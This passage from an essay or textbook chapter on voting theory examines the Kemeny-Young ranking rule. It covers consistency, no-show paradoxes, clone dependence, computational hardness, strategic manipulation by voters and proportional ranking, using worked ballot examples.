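The argument from evidence depends heavily on the assumption that votes are independent. Conitzer and Sandholm show that if there is no restriction on how votes may depend on one another, every voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimate for some noise model. To build the model for a given rule, take each possible truth and assign probability zero to every set of ballots for which the rule would return something else. Under this model, the rule is always right. The model is implausible, but it shows that treating voting as a way to estimate a correct answer excludes no voting rule without an assumption about how the votes are related.

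Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to one another, and this can make it right to violate the axiom. Suppose a newspaper endorses a, and its endorsement is as informative as the judgments of three ordinary voters. Its readers in two districts all follow it. Each district also has two voters who judge independently and prefer b. In each district alone, the evidence favours a by three judgments to two. In both districts together, the evidence favours b by four judgments to three, because the single endorsement counts only once.

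Like the newspaper, a voter's belief before the vote that a is probably better should count once, however many districts report. Pivato's results show that, for a fixed set of voters, an estimate that starts from unequal prior probabilities is still a rule that adds up points. But the points depend on the number of voters, so no single scoring rule matches the estimate once that number can change.

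The multiplication in the lemma is valid if the two groups are independent of each other, even if the votes within each group are dependent. If the districts had read different newspapers, someone who knew who had read what could have combined the evidence. But the axiom covers every way of splitting the voters, including splits that divide a household.

Young grants that one can quibble with the realism of these assumptions, but says that they only simplify the calculations. That is fair for some of them. If voters differ in skill, for example, the best rule for two options gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. On a central bank committee where two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, each of the two should have about 5.4 times the weight of each of the others. Weighted votes still add up across groups,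 so unequal skill is a reason to give up anonymity but not consistency. Shared sources of error are harder to set aside, as the newspaper example shows. Conitzer and Sandholm left open which rules would qualify if one relaxed independence only somewhat.

### Elections without a correct answer

Many people would reject the model for politics. In what Young calls the relativist view, which he describes as dominant in modern voting theory, voters differ because they want different things. No ranking is correct, and a vote should find a fair compromise between opinions that all deserve a hearing. Conitzer and Sandholm also distinguish voting to reach a compromise from voting to find a correct answer. They apply their results only to the second purpose, which they find especially sensible for tasks such as selecting documents. For votes that aim at a compromise, Conitzer and colleagues think it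 makes more sense to worry about whether voters can manipulate the rule. Pivato also doubts that the statistical reading is most plausible for choosing between preferences.

Young defends what he calls the rationalist view, which he attributes to the eighteenth-century founders of the subject. A jury can be right or wrong about whether the defendant committed the crime, and people who share an objective can be right or wrong about how to achieve it. For example, the members of a central bank's board may all want the highest long-run growth and disagree only about whether raising interest rates will help. A company's directors may agree that they want profits and disagree about which chief executive will deliver them.

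Many political disagreements have this form, but many others are about values. Two voters who disagree about how to divide a budget between schools and pensions may agree about every fact. For them, p has no meaning, and neither does the factor p/(1 − p) by which an agreement is supposed to raise the likelihood of a ranking, so the lemma gives no reason to want either kind of consistency.

Young argues that the two views can lead to the same rule. For a rationalist, Kemeny-Young gives the most likely ranking. A relativist can arrive at it without any notion of truth, through the slightly weakened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. This supports Kemeny-Young more than it supports the consistency axiom, because the relativist's route assumes consistency as one of its conditions. Someone who does not believe in a correct ranking still needs a reason based on fairness to accept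 consistency.

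## What does one give up by choosing Kemeny-Young?

Kemeny-Young is the only neutral ranking rule that is consistent and follows majorities, so anyone who insists on those properties has to accept its weaknesses too. The table compares it with scoring rules (those that never give a lower place more points than a higher one) and with three other Condorcet methods.

| | Scoring rules | Kemeny-Young | Copeland | Minimax | Ranked pairs |
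|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent for winners | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Consistent for rankings | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Always elects the Condorcet winner | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Participation | yes | only with three candidates | no | only with three candidates | only with three candidates |
| Independent of clones | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Monotonic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
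| Quick to compute | yes | no | yes | yes | yes, with fixed tie-breaking |

A rule satisfies participation if no voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another, and a rule is independent of clones if adding a clone never affects the candidates outside the group. A rule is monotonic if a winner still wins after a voter moves them up in their ranking and changes nothing else.

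The entries on winners, participation and monotonicity for plurality, Borda and the Condorcet methods other than ranked pairs come from Felsenthal's survey of seventeen procedures. The row on rankings is based on Young and Levenglick's proof and Conitzer and Sandholm's counterexamples. Nicolaus Tideman, who proposed ranked pairs in 1987, designed it to be independent of clones and showed that it is monotonic.

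Kemeny-Young is monotonic because its scores are sums of margins. If a voter moves the winner x up one place, past y, every ranking with x above y gains two points and every other ranking loses two. Every ranking that starts with x gains two points, so the best of them is still the best overall.

Every Condorcet method fails stronger forms of monotonicity. *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules* (Woodall, 1997) shows that a winner can lose when voters move that candidate to the top of their ballots and also rearrange the others. In 3abc + 3bca + 3cab + 2acb + 2bac + 2cba, the majorities form a cycle with margins of 1. Suppose a tie-break elects a. If one bac voter switches to abc and the other to acb, the ballots become those of the two hiring panels combined, and c wins. Woodall's proof avoids the tie by changing the proportions slightly. The failure seems forgivable, since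 neither switch helps a against c, and one helps c against b.

### When voting backfires

A more serious problem is that people can lose by turning out. Suppose fifteen voters rank four candidates:

3adcb + 3adbc + 5dbca + 4bcad

Kemeny-Young returns dbca, which scores 24. This ranking overrides only one majority, a's margin of 5 over d. Four more voters then arrive and all cast dabc. The table shows the margins before and after, and what happens if the four cast cabd instead.

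| | Fifteen voters | With four dabc ballots | With four cabd ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| a over c | −3 | +1 | −7 |
| a over d | +5 | +1 | +9 |
| b over c | +9 | +13 | +5 |
| b over d | −7 | −11 | −3 |
| c over d | −7 | −11 | −3 |

With the four dabc ballots, a beats every other candidate by one vote and is the Condorcet winner. The four voters who cast them ranked d first, and d lost because they voted. This is a particularly bad no-show paradox, since the voters hurt their own favourite. Woodall notes that this can happen under Kemeny-Young but not under minimax. Minimax avoids it because a ballot with d on top raises each of d's margins by one and can't raise anyone else's worst margin by more than that.

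Minimax still has no-show paradoxes, though milder ones. Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, every Condorcet method that always names a single winner violates participation. One can see why from the same fifteen ballots.

Suppose such a rule satisfies participation and elects b from the fifteen ballots. Now six people join who put b first and d second. The winner must still be b, because any other result would be worse for them than not voting. But d now beats both b and a by one vote and c by thirteen, so the rule has to elect d. It therefore can't have elected b from the original fifteen ballots. The same reasoning excludes four other results.

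| Electorate | Supposed winner | Voters who join | New Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen voters | b | 6 with b first, d second | d |
| Fifteen voters | c | 6 with c first, d second | d |
| Fifteen voters | d | 4 with d first, a second | a |
| Nineteen, with four cabd ballots | a | 6 with a first, c second | c |
| Nineteen, with four cabd ballots | c | 4 with c first, b second | b |

The rule must therefore elect a when only the fifteen voters take part. When the four cabd voters join, the winner must be a or c, since otherwise they would have done better by staying home and getting a. The last two rows rule out both. This argument uses at most 25 voters, as does Moulin's own proof. According to Brandt and colleagues, a later proof needs only 12 voters, and no proof can work with fewer.

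Elections with three candidates are an exception. Moulin showed that minimax satisfies participation in these elections if a fixed order of the candidates breaks ties, and Kemeny-Young elects the same winners as minimax. Brandt and colleagues proved that any Condorcet method that satisfies participation with three candidates must choose its winners from among the minimax winners, provided that copying every ballot doesn't change its result. Copeland's rule doesn't always choose from among them, because it treats every majority cycle of three candidates as a tie.

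The paradox also depends on looking only at the winner. By voting, the four dabc voters changed the winner from d to a. But the resulting ranking, adbc, disagrees with their ballot about one pair of candidates, while dbca, the ranking without their votes, disagrees about two. If they judge the whole ranking by the number of disagreements, they did better by voting.

Kemeny-Young satisfies participation for rankings, meaning that voting never moves the resulting ranking farther from the voter's own ballot. Let r be the Kemeny-Young ranking without a new voter and r′ the ranking with them. The total distance from r to the other ballots is no greater than the total distance from r′. Once the new ballot is added, the total for r′ is no greater than the total for r, so the new ballot can't be farther from r′ than from r. Lederer and colleagues prove by similar addition that Squared Kemeny, the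 mean rule, also satisfies participation for rankings. Kemeny-Young satisfies both participation and consistency for rankings, but neither for winners.

### Consistency and participation are different demands

One might guess from this that consistency and participation always go together. They don't, even for winners.

The rule that elects whoever has the most last places is a scoring rule in Young's sense, so it is consistent. Suppose a and c have three last places each and b has one, so a and c tie. If one more person votes abc, c has four last places and wins alone, so this person's vote makes their least favorite candidate the sole winner.

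Minimax with three candidates and a fixed tie-break does the opposite. It satisfies participation but not consistency. In the example of the two hiring panels, a wins in each panel, but c wins when they merge. It helps to add the second panel's members to the first panel one at a time:

- After the three acb voters join, a still wins and beats both rivals head to head.
- After the first cba voter joins, a and c tie.
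- After the second cba voter joins, c wins alone.

The winner changes from a to c only when voters who prefer c to a are added, so nobody regrets having voted. This violates consistency because the second panel would have elected a on its own, a fact that isn't part of any individual's preferences.

The two demands do overlap when a rule elects a lone voter's first choice. If candidate x is among the winners and a voter who ranks x first joins the electorate, consistency makes x the sole winner, because that voter alone would elect only x. Under a consistent rule of this kind, people therefore never hurt their favourite by voting for them. This argument doesn't apply to the rule that counts last places, because that rule elects a lone voter's last choice.

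### Clones

Under Kemeny-Young, adding a near-copy of one option can change the winner. Take Condorcet's example of sixty voters, which Young recast as a choice between policies on crime. The margins are 6 for a over b, 24 for b over c and 10 for c over a. The rule returns bca, so b, longer prison sentences, wins. Now suppose someone proposes b′, a slightly worse version of b, and every voter ranks it directly below b. The rule then returns abb′c, so a wins, because putting both b and b′ above a would override two margins of 6, which together exceed the margin of 10 for c over a.

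| Without b′ | Score | With b′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bca | 28 | bb′ca | 106 |
| abc | 20 | abb′c | 110 |
| cab | −8 | cabb′ | 34 |

The winner is now a, hiring more police. No voter changed their mind about the first three policies, and nobody prefers b′ to b. Without b′, putting b first meant overriding a majority of 6 for a over b, and putting a first meant overriding a majority of 10 for c over a. With b′, putting b first means overriding the majority of 6 twice, once for each version of b, for a total of 12.

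Supporters of a therefore have a reason to propose b′ themselves. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) describes spoilers of this kind, where a newcomer makes the previous winner lose even though the newcomer loses overall and loses to that winner head to head.

Other rules have trouble with clones for different reasons:

- Plurality splits votes. If a beats b by five votes to four and a clone of a takes two of a's votes, b wins with four votes to three.
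- Borda rewards the larger team. On the ballots 3abc + 2bca, c is a clone of b, and it is only because c is running that b beats a.
- Copeland's rule counts victories over each clone separately. From the majority cycle abc + bca + cab, it elects all three candidates. If a clone of c enters directly below c on every ballot, only b and c win.
- Minimax goes wrong when the clones beat one another. Suppose that ten of eighteen voters prefer a to d. If a has two clones, b and c, and the three form a cycle with margins of 6, minimax elects d, whose worst defeat is only by 2.

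Ranked pairs handles the sixty ballots correctly. It locks in b over c, then c over a, and skips a over b because the first two results already put b above a. The same happens with b′. The rule compares majorities by size but never adds them, so a second copy of a majority carries no extra weight. Thomas Zavist and Tideman adjusted the tie-breaking in 1989 to make ranked pairs fully independent of clones.

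Kemeny-Young is consistent for rankings because it adds up majorities, but it is not independent of clones. By Young and Levenglick's theorem, no neutral ranking rule that follows majorities in their sense is both consistent and independent of clones.

Someone who cares more about spoilers and participation than about consistency might prefer Split Cycle, the rule that Ding and colleagues characterise. It discards the smallest majority in each cycle and elects every candidate who is then undefeated. In the sixty-voter example it elects b, whether or not b′ runs. Adding a voter who ranks x above y can cause y to defeat x under ranked pairs, but never under Split Cycle. But Split Cycle is a Condorcet method, so it can't be consistent for winners, and it may elect several candidates.

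### How hard it is to find the ranking

Copeland's rule and minimax need only the head-to-head counts and a little arithmetic. Kemeny-Young requires finding the best of all possible rankings, of which there are about 3.6 million for ten candidates and more than two billion billion for twenty.

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that finding a Kemeny-Young ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every set of ballots. Lederer and colleagues note that this remains true even when the number of ballots is fixed. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel found in 2005 that deciding whether a given candidate wins is probably harder than the standard NP-complete problems. It is as hard as any problem a computer could solve quickly if it could submit one batch of NP problems and get all the answers at once.

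In practice, most elections are much easier to compute than this suggests. If every candidate in some group beats every candidate outside it, the group takes the top places. Otherwise the ranking would put some outsider directly above a group member who beats them, which Kemeny-Young never does. A twelve-candidate race whose only cycle involves three candidates is therefore no harder than a three-candidate race.

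Large majorities further reduce the number of rankings to search. Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes*, prove that with m candidates, if more than a share 1 − 1/m of the voters prefer x to y, every Kemeny-Young ranking puts x above y. With twelve candidates, the threshold is about 92%. The proof shows that if a ranking put y above x, swapping them would improve it, even if every candidate between them counted against the swap as much as possible.

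Nadja Betzler and colleagues showed earlier that if at least three quarters of the voters decide each of candidate x's comparisons with the other candidates, then the candidates who beat x all go above x and the rest go below, so the two groups can be ranked separately. Phung and Hamel lower the threshold to 72.8% for six candidates and 74% for twelve.

If large cycles remain, a program can still avoid checking every ranking. For each set of candidates, it finds the best order for them if they fill the top places. The set's score against the remaining candidates doesn't depend on its internal order, so the program can build each answer from the answers for smaller sets. Twenty candidates have about a million sets, which is easy, and thirty have about a billion, which is manageable, but forty have about a trillion.

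Beyond that, one can use integer programming. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each pair of candidates, recording who is ranked higher, and constraints on each group of three to rule out cycles. Lederer and colleagues describe this approach as reasonably efficient for Kemeny-Young. For the mean rule, whose squared distances make the program more complicated, they found exact rankings of up to 80 candidates, using three to five random rankings as the ballots. Some cases took up to nine times as long as the median. It should therefore also be possible to solve Kemeny-Young problems with around 80 candidates, but there is no guarantee that a particular one will finish in a reasonable time.

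Fast methods also find rankings whose total distance is close to the minimum. They are of limited use in an election, because a nearly optimal ranking might not put the Condorcet winner first, and the losers could fairly ask for the exact result.

Voters also need to understand how their ballots produced the winner. Felsenthal thinks Copeland's rule is easier to explain, and quicker to compute when there are many candidates. He still prefers Kemeny-Young for electing one person, because most such elections have few candidates, and Copeland's rule then ends in ties more often.

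### Gaining by misreporting

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if three or more candidates can win, the only strategyproof rules that always elect a single winner are dictatorships. Rules that produce whole rankings might do better, since they allow more ways to compromise.

Lederer (2026) proves in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* that no anonymous ranking rule is strategyproof if it always puts x above y when every voter does. The proof assumes that voters prefer rankings that disagree with their own about fewer pairs of candidates. The theorem covers elections with five or more candidates and an even number of voters, and elections with four candidates when the number of voters is a multiple of four.

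The proof used a SAT solver, as did the proof of the eight-voter theorem about consistency. For five candidates and two voters, the formula had 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses, and the solver showed in less than a minute that no assignment of the variables satisfies it. The readable proof for this case is more than twenty pages long, so Lederer also checked the theorem with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

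Kemeny-Young returns the majority order whenever the majorities form one. By a separate theorem, no rule with this property is strategyproof with four candidates and three or more voters.

In Lederer's example, five voters cast abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. Kemeny-Young returns dabc, which disagrees with the fourth ballot about four pairs. If the fourth voter casts cbda instead of bcda, then acdb, cdab and dacb tie for the best score. If the tie-break picks cdab, the result disagrees with bcda about only three pairs.

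The lie can also work without a tie-break. Suppose that d beats a and b by 21 votes each, a beats b by 21, c beats d by 21, and a and b each beat c by 11. Kemeny-Young returns dabc with a score of 64, ahead of cdab with 62. If one bcda voter casts cbda instead, b's margin over c falls to 9 and the two scores swap, so the winner is c, whom this voter prefers to d.

To measure how much a voter can gain by lying, Lederer counts the pairs of candidates on which the result agrees with the voter's real ranking, and divides the count after the lie by the count before it. A rule's incentive ratio is the largest possible value of this ratio.

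| Rule | Incentive ratio with m candidates | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules | no limit | no limit |
| Kemeny-Young | between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | between 35 and 45 |
| Squared Kemeny | m(m − 1)/2 | 45 |
| Minimal Compromise | m − 2 | 8 |

The formulas hold for four or more candidates. The ratio has no upper limit for scoring rules because a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting even when the honest result is the exact reverse of their ranking, which makes its denominator zero. Under Kemeny-Young, such a voter can't gain, because any change to their ballot raises the honest result's score by at least as much as any other ranking's. The Minimal Compromise rule, which orders candidates by the worst place that any voter gives them, has a much lower ratio, but it lets one hostile voter push a candidate to the bottom.

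These are worst cases, and a voter would need to know a lot about the other ballots to exploit one. Kemeny-Young also satisfies a weaker condition that Walter Bossert and Yves Sprumont proposed in 2014. By misreporting their preferences, a voter can never produce a ranking between their real ranking and the result of voting honestly, meaning one on a shortest path of swaps from one to the other. Squared Kemeny fails even this condition.

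With three candidates and suitable tie-breaking, Kemeny-Young is strategyproof when voters care about the whole ranking. This guarantee doesn't cover an election for mayor, where voters care only about who wins, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that the rule can be manipulated. But every reasonable alternative can be manipulated too, so manipulability seems a weak reason to reject Kemeny-Young.

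### Majorities that decide everything

In the example of the traveller sorting hotels, a ranking with more than half the weight decided the whole Kemeny-Young result. Even a ranking with well below half the weight can dominate if the other rankings disagree with each other. Lederer and colleagues ranked 25 cities by income per head, air quality and hours of sunshine, with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first seven cities in the Kemeny-Young ranking are the seven richest, in order of income. The mean rule keeps San Francisco and New York at the top but moves Zurich from third to tenth and Dubai from eleventh to fifth.

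With more than two different rankings, the mean rule is only roughly proportional. A ranking with 80% of the weight can disagree with the result on at most half of all pairs, and a ranking with more than half the weight is never completely reversed. But Lederer and colleagues found that with a small number of candidates, a ranking with about 17% of the weight can be completely reversed.

Later work studies stronger guarantees. *Proportional Rank Aggregation with Generalized Kemeny Utilities*, by Aziz, Lederer and Sharara, starts from a condition that Lederer proposed in 2026. For example, if a ranking has 40% of the weight, the result should agree with it on at least 40% of all pairs, rounded down. The paper gives an example with six candidates and two opposite rankings, abcdef with 60% of the weight and fedcba with 40%. There are fifteen pairs, so the result should agree with abcdef on at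 least nine and with fedcba on at least six. Kemeny-Young returns abcdef, which agrees with fedcba on none. The ranking abfedc meets both requirements exactly.

But abfedc gives the minority little, because the majority chose both of the top places and the minority only ordered the rest. Aziz and colleagues therefore let agreements about higher places count for more. With weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the first five places, the two sides are entitled to 77 and 51 of 129 points. abfedc gives the minority only 17, while cdbaef gives the majority 77 and the minority 52. The top candidate in cdbaef, c, is the third choice of the majority and the fourth choice of the minority.

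Whether a proportional ranking always exists depends on how fast the weights grow toward the top. Aziz and colleagues show that a comparison at any place can weigh at most one more than the total weight of all comparisons at lower places. With six candidates, this allows a weight of up to 120 for first place and 24 for second. If first place exceeds its limit, some sets of ballots have no proportional ranking, because the lower places don't carry enough weight to compensate whoever loses first place.

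An election for a single office is the extreme case, because only first place matters. The office can't be shared, so proportionality gives no reason to abandon majority rule there. A hiring committee that expects to make offers to several people on its list does have a reason to want proportionality, but it would have to give up the guarantee that its list follows majorities.
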